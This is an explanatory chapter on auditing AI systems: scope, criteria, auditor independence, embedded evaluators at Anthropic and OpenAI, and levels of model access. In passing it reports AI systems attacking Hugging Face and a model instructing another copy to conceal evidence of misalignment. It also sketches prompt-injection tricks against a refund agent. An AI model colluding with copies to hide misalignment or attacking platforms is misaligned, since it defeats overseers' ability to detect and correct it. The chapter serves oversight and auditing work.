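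For companies that build on other companies' models, the best compromise is probably a narrow audit that openly relies on someone else's broader one. Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of such a company fully credible only if an auditor has also examined the frontier model or system it builds on. If nobody has, a retailer's auditor, for example, can still count wrong refunds but should tell readers that the model itself is unexamined.

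The scope must also state which risks the auditor will consider. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories for frontier developers:

- **Intentional misuse:** people use a system to do harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or the development of weapons.
- **Unintended system behaviour:** a system acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend, for example by permanently deleting important files. Harm from unreliable performance belongs here.
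- **Information security:** someone steals or tampers with models, research or customers' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena:** harm develops through people's interaction with AI, as in emotional dependence or the facilitation of self-harm.

They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm, such as invented citations in a book about machine learning. This is reasonable evidence that the list covers the kinds of harm people already report, but weaker evidence that it covers harms that have not happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as the loss of skills as people rely on AI for analysis.

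For the refund agent, the audit might cover how the configuration live on 1 March handles typed requests and photographs of receipts. The scope might include unintended behaviour but exclude deliberate fraud and the developer's security. Readers would then know not to treat a favourable conclusion as evidence that the agent can resist fraud.

### Where criteria come from

Auditors can draw criteria from several sources, and the choice affects what they can conclude.

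| Type of criterion | Example for the refund agent or its model | Who sets it | What an auditor can conclude if it is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | No more than five wrong decisions per thousand requests | The retailer or its supplier | The agent performs as specified |
| Law | Online shoppers may withdraw from most purchases within 14 days | Legislators | The retailer's practice is lawful on this point |
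| Ethical principle | The agent treats customers fairly | Companies, professional bodies, international organisations | The agent is fair in the sense the auditor chose |
| Management-system standard | A named manager reviews the agent's errors on schedule | Standards bodies | The retailer manages the agent in an orderly way |
| Safety framework | The developer tests each new model for its ability to assist cyberattacks | The model's developer | The developer keeps its own commitments |

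Technical specifications are the easiest to test, but someone must first show that the specified performance is good enough. Laws carry more authority, though legislators often write them in general terms that auditors must interpret. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues find few substantive safety standards in existing regulation. Companies generally have to adopt some safety and security policy, but jurisdictions differ in how detailed or demanding it must be.

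Ethical principles can cover conduct that the law permits, but people who agree on a principle may disagree about what it means. Suppose 100 customers in each of two regions request refunds, and 90 of the requests from the first region are valid but only 60 from the second. An agent that decides every case correctly will approve 90% of the first region's requests and 60% of the second's. That is fair if fairness means treating valid claims alike, but not if it means equal approval rates. To equalise the rates, the agent would have to refuse valid claims or pay invalid ones. An auditor cannot use better measurements to settle which definition is right, so someone has to choose one before the audit and defend the choice.

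The best-known management-system standard for AI is the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It requires an organisation to set policies for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, and monitor and improve its work. Outside bodies can certify organisations against it. Because it applies to organisations of every kind, it does not set an acceptable error rate for handling refunds or any other task.

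Frontier AI companies write safety frameworks that set out which dangers they will test for and what protections they will apply. These frameworks are often more specific than the law about risks such as assistance with weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires providers that follow it to maintain one, called a Safety and Security Framework.

### The state of European standards

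The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems and relies on technical standards to fill in the detail. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission finds that a standard accurately reflects the law, it submits a reference to the standard for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

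The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers the quality-management systems that Article 17 of the act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a wider set that will include risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it applies across sectors and deals with how a company organises its work rather than how often its systems fail.

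Companies cannot rely on an older certificate alone. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. It found that neither standard provides the strategy for regulatory compliance, including conformity assessment, that Article 17 requires.

Work on the standards has taken longer than planned. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the organisations decided in October 2025 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2027. Until the remaining standards are ready,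 auditors must work out for themselves what many of the act's requirements mean in practice.

### Turning "the model is robust" into a criterion

A usable criterion is relevant, complete, measurable and clear enough for different auditors to interpret it the same way. The number of conversations the refund agent closes per hour is measurable but irrelevant to its reliability. Criteria that count only wrong payments are incomplete, because an agent could meet them by refusing every request. If the retailer promises an answer "within a reasonable time", the criterion is unclear, because one auditor may accept an hour and another a week.

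The easiest property to measure is often not the one that matters. Mökander and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, a test with 817 questions from 38 fields, including health care and politics. It produces a clear percentage, but a model with a high score may still make false statements in a specialised field. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

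Suppose the retailer claims that "the model is robust". To turn this into a criterion, the auditor and the retailer have to make several decisions:

1. **Identify the subject.** The model alone does not pay refunds. The claim should concern the whole agent, with the instructions, tools and filters that customers encounter.
2. **Choose a meaning.** Mökander and colleagues use "robustness" for how well a model reacts to unexpected prompts or unusual cases. The word can also refer to even performance across groups of people, or to resistance to deliberate attacks. Here the retailer means that the agent copes with unusual but honest requests.
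3. **List the conditions.** The retailer's records show three common difficulties: messages with many spelling mistakes, messages that mix two languages, and photographs of receipts.
4. **Define failure.** A decision is wrong if at least two of three trained reviewers, working separately from the corrected refund policy, would have decided differently.
5. **Set a limit and give a reason for it.** The retailer allows five wrong decisions per thousand ordinary requests. It accepts ten for difficult ones, because customers can ask staff to reconsider a refusal. The limit applies to each type of request separately, so that good results on spelling mistakes cannot hide bad results on photographs.
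6. **Fix the period.** The auditor will draw requests from the whole of March and check whether the configuration changed during the month.

The criterion now reads: "In March, the refund agent in its live configuration made no more than ten wrong decisions per thousand requests of each listed type." An auditor can test whether this is true, but it is much narrower than the original claim. It does not cover attacks, such as a customer typing an instruction to ignore the refund policy. The retailer must either add a criterion for attacks or stop calling the agent "robust" without qualification.

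Two auditors could check that the definition of failure is clear by separately classifying the same 200 decisions. If they often disagree, the definition needs work. They should also settle the criterion before they see any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the questions, measures and pass marks in advance, so that nobody can choose a flattering standard afterwards.

Even a good criterion can lose its value once a company optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If the retailer's engineers know that auditors will test only three types of request, they may improve the agent on those three and neglect handwritten notes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the goals of auditing to stay general and durable while auditors adapt their methods. This also helps because standards bodies often take years to revise a document, while AI can change within months.

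Commitments about how a company is run are harder to make precise. The EU's code of practice requires developers to allocate responsibility for serious risks and to promote a healthy risk culture. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) uses legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries to turn the duty to allocate responsibility into a detailed checklist. The duty covers risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An auditor can check whether a developer has assigned each of these and given the people concerned enough staff, money and information. A healthy culture is much harder to verify, because a company could complete every item on a checklist while its engineers were still afraid to object to a launch.

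### Criteria written by the auditee

A company that writes its own criteria can make them easy to meet. The retailer could set its limit at fifty wrong decisions per thousand, define a disputed refusal as "resolved" once the customer stops writing, or leave out photographs because the agent reads them badly. An auditor could then truthfully report that the agent met every criterion. Accountants guard against this by requiring criteria to be relevant, complete and neutral, meaning free from bias.

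Developers' safety frameworks can also be too narrow to serve as the only audit criteria. Brundage and colleagues compared their four categories of risk with the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The policies fully covered information security but only partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour and emergent social phenomena. An auditor who used only these policies would have no basis for judging the risks they leave out.

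Defenders of these frameworks can reply that auditors often have no better criteria. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI. They also report that the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not cover emergent social phenomena, and that the EU's code of practice covers them only in part. If auditors waited for binding standards, they would leave some serious risks unexamined. A company's own commitments at least give auditors something definite to check, and a developer that breaks a public promise cannot easily argue that the standard was unfair.

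Auditors have reason to use a company's own criteria, but not to rely on them alone. They can judge whether the criteria are adequate before applying them, compare them with those of similar companies, and tell readers who wrote them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and to add criteria from independent experts where existing ones are insufficient. Where no criteria exist, auditors can begin with open-ended exploration, which Mökander and colleagues call a risk audit.

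Under another proposal that Brundage and colleagues discuss, governments would state how much risk is acceptable in certain areas, and private institutions would find efficient ways to stay below that level. This would take the most important decision away from the auditee, but governments would have to express acceptable risk in measurable terms.

Moving the work to a standards committee does not fully remove the conflict of interest, because companies may send their own experts to write the rules. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the committee that writes the AI standards. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has now asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards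 for AI* (2026). If outsiders can see who proposed a limit and why, they can challenge a weak criterion before auditors use it.

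## Choosing the auditor and securing independence

Good criteria are of little use if the auditor has reasons to overlook failures. Suppose the refund agent made nine wrong decisions per thousand in March, when the retailer had promised at most five. An employee who reports this may annoy the manager who decides on promotions, and an outside firm that reports it may lose next year's contract. A government inspector faces neither risk but may lack the skill to find the errors. A consumer group would gladly publish them but cannot see the conversation logs.

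### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Access | Expertise | Incentives | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal audit team** | Potentially everything, at any time | Knows the system well, but may share its builders' assumptions | Pay and promotion depend on the company | Usually none |
| **Firm or non-profit engaged by the developer** | Whatever the agreement grants | Can specialise and compare several companies | May want more fees or more access | Depends on the agreement |
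| **Government body** | Voluntary, or compulsory where the law allows | Often struggles to hire and keep specialists | Needs no fee from the auditee, but may face political pressure | Depends on the law and on official secrecy |
| **Uninvited outsiders** | Usually what any customer can see | Varies widely | Often gain attention by finding faults | Wide, though companies may threaten legal action |

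An internal audit team can examine a system before release, when changes are still easy to make. It can also look at abandoned experiments, ask the engineers what worries them, and later check that a repair worked. A company can protect the team's independence by having it report to the board and letting only the board dismiss its head. Outsiders still have good reason to distrust a company's assessment of itself. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. Brundage and colleagues treat the crashes as a warning against self-certification, because commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

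An outside organisation can examine several competing companies, none of which would give a rival's internal auditors the same access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, access to their most capable internal models.

Brundage and colleagues argue that private organisations should conduct most audits of frontier AI, under public supervision. The systems change quickly, and most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and adapt to each new design. Private auditing would also keep any single institution from gaining too much power over AI, since governments already write and enforce the rules. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading work.

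Several contributors to that proposal work for organisations that stand to gain from it. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce assess AI models, and UL Solutions sells product testing and certification. The contributors do not speak for their employers and may not endorse every claim. Their point about speed is convincing, but their evidence about expertise is mixed. They report that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only query a model as an ordinary customer does. A few had tested deeper access, including to models' written reasoning and internal documents, and some of those few worked with government institutes.

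The argument for public bodies is that they can examine companies without their consent. A private auditor usually needs an invitation, and only a few AI developers have volunteered for outside assessment. A legislature can fund a public auditor from taxes, question its head in public and give it the right to demand records. The Netherlands Court of Audit could therefore report that the police had not checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. A firm hired by the police might have found the same fault, but the police could have required the firm to keep it confidential. Public bodies are also better placed to examine dangers that require secret knowledge, such as a model's ability to help design nuclear weapons. Their independence is weakest when the government has a stake in the result, for example because it wants a national company to succeed.

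Outsiders can investigate a company without its invitation or a government mandate, and they sometimes catch what hired auditors and public authorities miss. This happened with Wirecard, a German payments company. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years. When *Financial Times* journalists reported irregularities in 2019, the German financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against two of them. In 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had listed as cash probably did not exist.

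AI developers are harder to examine from outside. In 2026, AI systems run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the argument, since it was preparing to work inside AI companies itself. The argument is still sound within its limits, because evaluators cannot test a model without access to it.

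Outsiders also risk a lawsuit or a closed account if their tests break a company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues want "safe harbours" that protect researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. Some outsiders have interests of their own. For example, a damaging report benefits an investor who has bet against the company's shares, so readers need to see the report's method and data.

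### How payment and selection bias results

A company that hires its own auditors can bias the result even if all of them are honest. Suppose the refund agent's true error rate is six per thousand, just above the limit of five. An auditor who draws 1,000 decisions at random will, by chance, find five errors or fewer about 45% of the time. If the retailer hires three auditors separately and publishes only the best result, the chance that at least one of them passes the agent is

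1 − 0.55³ ≈ 0.83

The agent does not meet its claim, yet the retailer has an 83% chance of getting a favourable report. Auditors also differ in how strictly they judge doubtful cases, and companies soon learn which ones are lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Payment also gives the auditor a motive to be lenient, because an auditor who fails this year's client may lose next year's contract. The auditor can be lenient without lying, by accepting the retailer's explanation for a strange refusal or by stopping the search after one clean sample. Competition among auditors can make this worse, because a client who only wants a certificate has no reason to pay for a thorough search.

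Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Enron's fees to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, were $52 million in 2000. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who handled the account. A rule that limited each client's share of the whole firm's revenue would have missed this dependence.

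An auditor that takes no fee can still depend on the auditee. METR is funded by donations, and its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. But AI companies have given it free use of their models, which it needs for its research, and a company that disliked its conclusions could stop cooperating. Even so, in May 2026 METR publicly called the evidence in part of an Anthropic risk report inadequate (METR, 2026).

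### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest measurements of these biases come from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement.

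Working with the regulator, the researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group went on choosing and paying its auditors. For the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
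- In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that agreed with these re-checks.

The researchers also re-checked plants that still used the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in their smoke, but the researchers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the terms of the work mattered more than the auditors' characters. In 2015 the regulator adopted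 random assignment for its audit scheme.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each one contributed. Its lessons also apply better to some AI audits than to others. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, and a second reviewer can judge the same refund decisions from the logs. But when an expert judges that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, nobody can check that judgement by repeating a measurement. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, which gave owners a strong reason to clean up once the readings became accurate. A developer that faces no penalty might accept a bad report without fixing the problems.

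### Remedies and their weaknesses

The easiest remedy is to make auditors disclose their financial ties so that readers can discount what they say, but people seem to be bad at discounting. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not correct for it enough. Disclosure is still useful because it shows regulators which ties they may need to ban.

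Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions. An auditor who hopes for a job at a developer may treat it leniently, and one who has just left a developer may have to audit former colleagues' work or their own. These waiting periods are unusually burdensome in frontier AI, where a few companies employ many of the people who understand the systems. Rules for individuals also don't prevent a company from buying the whole auditor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of the organisations it has since engaged as assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

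Assigning auditors and pooling their funding address the causes of bias more directly. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, pick one at random for each developer and pay the fee from a levy on the industry. But a random draw could assign an expert in medical imaging to a system that handles refunds, so the regulator must understand the work well enough to match auditors to systems. Developers will object to showing their secrets to someone they did not choose. Auditors may also do the minimum if good work no longer brings them clients, so it is essential to re-check their audits.

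A levy also fails if companies can choose whom they pay. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US banking regulator, was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and a lender could join or leave by changing its type of charter. Countrywide, a mortgage company that nearly failed in the financial crisis, switched to its supervision in 2007. Congress later abolished the agency.

In accreditation, a recognised body checks that an auditor is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. These requirements can keep out certifiers who know nothing about AI management, but the organisation seeking a certificate still selects and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 42001 also sets no acceptable error rate, so an accredited auditor who is well qualified to judge how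 the retailer manages its agent may still be poorly qualified to judge whether the agent decides refunds correctly.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and specialities. Strict accreditation requirements can protect the public from bad audits, but meeting them costs a small newcomer proportionally more than a large firm. Established auditors therefore have a commercial reason to support strict requirements, which can protect them from competition.

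Someone also has to check the auditors' work after they qualify. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this for firms that audit listed companies. The board inspects samples of completed audits and can fine or bar firms. It also writes auditing standards, which the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government approval of its standards, the power to revoke accreditation, and enough freedom to keep up with the industry.

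Such a supervisor resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, but its test is weaker because the accounting board's inspectors mainly review an auditor's files, whereas Gujarat's engineers measured the smoke again. A supervisor can also be compromised. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and then altered some of its past work. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $50 million in 2019. A supervisor can also hardly ban an auditor that nobody can replace. Four firms audit most of the world's large listed companies, and frontier AI has even fewer experienced assessors. One assessor, METR, now works inside Anthropic and also has an agreement with OpenAI.

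### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 both companies promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and both signed a White House accord that includes a pledge on outside auditing. The agreements that followed differ a good deal from each other.

Anthropic acted first, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

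The end of the veto matters more than the earlier record might suggest. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But published reviews cannot show whether a company has used a veto fairly, because any reviews it blocked would not be among them.

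Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners are public officials with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring its models to large businesses. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to want the models to look safe. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

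OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Two of them set out their terms in detail, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
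|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| **Access** | "Employee-like", including internal tools, company equipment and workspace | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal only, with selected evaluations, transcripts and safety-case documents | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and records, monitoring systems and some researchers |
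| **Redaction** | Certain sensitive findings | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| **Other publication terms** | Anthropic has no veto | No results on internal-only models | Nothing learned from staff conversations, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's refusals and how those refusals affected its conclusions. METR seems to have more freedom. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

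Contact with employees is the most disputed point. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx argues that employees show evaluators what they are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under this rule, an engineer who wants to report that someone switched off a safety monitor may well keep quiet.

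OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The rule that Apollo must confirm what employees tell it is partly reasonable, since staff can be mistaken and careful auditors look for a second source anyway. But the company under examination may be the only second source. Apollo's main protection is its right to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and to explain how this limits its conclusions.

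Redaction is harder to judge because some secrecy is legitimate. The most useful safeguard is the evaluator's right to describe what is missing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In a companion assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know that this evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about it.

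Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such judgement. The science of how people might lose control of AI is young, and companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. In Cotra's view, safety standards cannot develop if the evidence stays hidden. This is a strong argument against replacing publication with embedded evaluators, but a weaker one against having them at all, because evaluators who have seen the evidence can say which parts the public most needs. Transluce also accepts that embedded assessments cannot replace public transparency.

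The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a larger gap, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before release, and Transluce's public report will not cover it. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has the authority to act on them, but it belongs to the organisation being audited. Brundage and colleagues propose also giving the full report to a regulator in some cases.

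Companies can weaken a report by delaying it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods and that its principles for outside assessors ask for time to fix the problems they find before publication. Security researchers accept similar delays so that a company can repair a flaw before attackers exploit it. That reason does not apply to a finding that a company exaggerated its safety testing. Without a firm deadline, a developer could hold back a report until it had replaced the model, when few people would still care about the result.

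The word "auditor" fits some of these organisations better than others. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but it works primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. METR once said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, nevertheless count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first audits of frontier AI.

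Compared with the reforms in Gujarat, these agreements address payment more than selection. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. But OpenAI and Anthropic both chose their evaluators, and OpenAI can screen the people Transluce sends. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore have to write its first report while OpenAI is still deciding how much access to give it next.

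## Getting access and gathering evidence

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. To check how often the refund agent decides wrongly, an auditor may need little more than the retailer's records and some trial requests. Showing that something never happens is harder. Suppose the retailer, whose earlier criteria left out deliberate attacks, now claims that no message from a customer can make the agent pay a refund that the policy forbids. Testing could refute this claim with one successful trick but could never prove it, because customers can write an almost unlimited variety of messages.

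### One claim at three levels of access

With black-box access, the auditor can send messages to the agent and see its replies and payments. The auditor might pretend that a manager has approved the refund, hide an instruction in a photograph of a receipt, or write in a language that the retailer never tested. If one of these tricks works, the claim is false, but even a hundred failed tricks would not prove it true, because an untried one might still work.

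Grey-box access adds some information about the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Language models usually choose words partly at random, according to these probabilities. Suppose a message gives the model a 2% chance of writing "approve" instead of "refuse". An auditor who sends it 20 times and sees only the replies has about a 67% chance of getting 20 refusals (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If the auditor can also read the probabilities, they will spot the weakness on the first attempt and can reword the message to raise the chance of approval. The 2% matters to the retailer because a thief who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one payment (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

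White-box access is access to the whole model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) includes in this the weights, the activations (the numbers that the model computes while it processes a message), the gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Gradients show how the output would change if the input changed slightly, so a program can use them to find the edits to a message that would most increase the chance of approval. The activations may reveal whether the model treats a customer's forged "note from the manager" like the retailer's own instructions. Further training can show how easily the model's refusals can be removed, and whether it has abilities that it does not normally display.

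An auditor with this much access can also change the model's activations directly, which no customer can do. A failure produced that way shows a weakness in the model, but the auditor still has to find a message that causes the same failure before calling the retailer's claim false.

Even with white-box access, an auditor cannot prove the claim, and the best evidence for part of it may lie outside the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how a company built and deployed a system, including its source code, training data and internal test results. Suppose the retailer's payment program checks the date of every order and rejects late refunds whatever the model requests. The auditor can read and test this short program to establish that no message will produce a refund after the deadline. However, the program cannot determine whether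 a coat arrived damaged, so the auditor still has to test the model for those refunds.

The retailer can show the auditor its payment program but not the model's weights, which belong to the developer. The auditor may therefore know the application thoroughly but know very little about the model inside it. People also define "white-box" access differently, so the label alone is not enough to tell what an auditor saw. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues treat them separately. A useful audit report lists what the auditor could examine.

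### How access has changed since 2024

Casper and colleagues made an early and influential case that black-box access is not enough. Since nobody can try every input, auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss rare failures or behaviour deliberately hidden in the model. They also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If the refund agent resists a trick, a black-box auditor cannot tell whether the model recognised it or a filter blocked the message before it reached the model, and so cannot tell whether the agent would still resist the trick if someone switched off the filter.

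mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional black-box auditor, disagreed and dismissed the paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside universities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) took a middle position, arguing that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that the open question is when an auditor needs more. It argued that documents and code describe a system indirectly, while queries produce concrete evidence about the system itself. Queries also work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access.

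The paper goes too far in saying that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because that holds only if the auditor tests the configuration that customers use and the system behaves the same way under test. Its main point is sound, though, and suits audits of how a system treats people. An employer's hiring tool can discriminate whatever its source code looks like, and the quickest way to find out is often to send it matched applications. The claim that querying is always better is harder to defend. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing, but the retailer's payment program is a counterexample.

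When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had involved black-box access and limited documentation. Developers have since given testers considerably more access. Some models are now provided with safeguards removed, as they were for SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers biological risks, and for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). During METR's (2026) work on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with its developer's intentions. The embedded assessors who started work this autumn also have access to some training data, internal records and staff.

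Most of this new access is to model versions without safeguards and to information about the company. The assessors' published terms include much less about weights and gradients. Assessors have therefore gained much more outside-the-box access, but it is less clear that they have gained more of the white-box access discussed in the 2024 paper.

### Kinds of evidence and how they mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to see model internals, training processes, and records of computing power and governance, and to interview staff. None of these sources is reliable by itself.

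| Evidence | What it can contribute | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | The refund policy, the agent's instructions, minutes of the decision to launch | Staff may ignore the documents, or may have written them for the auditor |
| **Interviews** | Worries and workarounds that nobody wrote down | People forget, guess and protect colleagues, and managers may choose who speaks |
| **Logs** | What the agent decided, and when | Entries may be missing, and a log does not show whether a decision was right |
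| **Compute records** | Which models the developer trained and ran | Rented chips may not appear, and someone may have mislabelled a job |
| **Developer's tests, repeated** | Whether the developer reported its results correctly | A repeated test reproduces any flaw in its design |
| **Auditor's own tests** | Failures that the developer did not look for | The requests may be unrealistic, or the auditor may set up the system badly |

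Auditors can reduce these risks by comparing records that different people control. Suppose the agent's logs for March show 9,400 refunds but the retailer's bank statement shows 10,000. The missing 600 may be refunds that staff paid by hand, or decisions that the agent made while the logging system was down. An auditor who samples only from the logs will miss all 600. Wrongful refusals don't appear on a bank statement, so the auditor has to look for them in complaints and telephone records.

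Auditors can use compute records to run a similar check on the model's developer. A company that runs 10,000 chips for 30 days has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for. If its disclosed training runs and services explain 5.5 million, the auditor can ask the engineers about the other 1.7 million. The chips may have stood idle, run hundreds of small experiments, or trained an undisclosed model, and the auditor cannot tell which from the totals alone.

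### From the exact version to the search for failures

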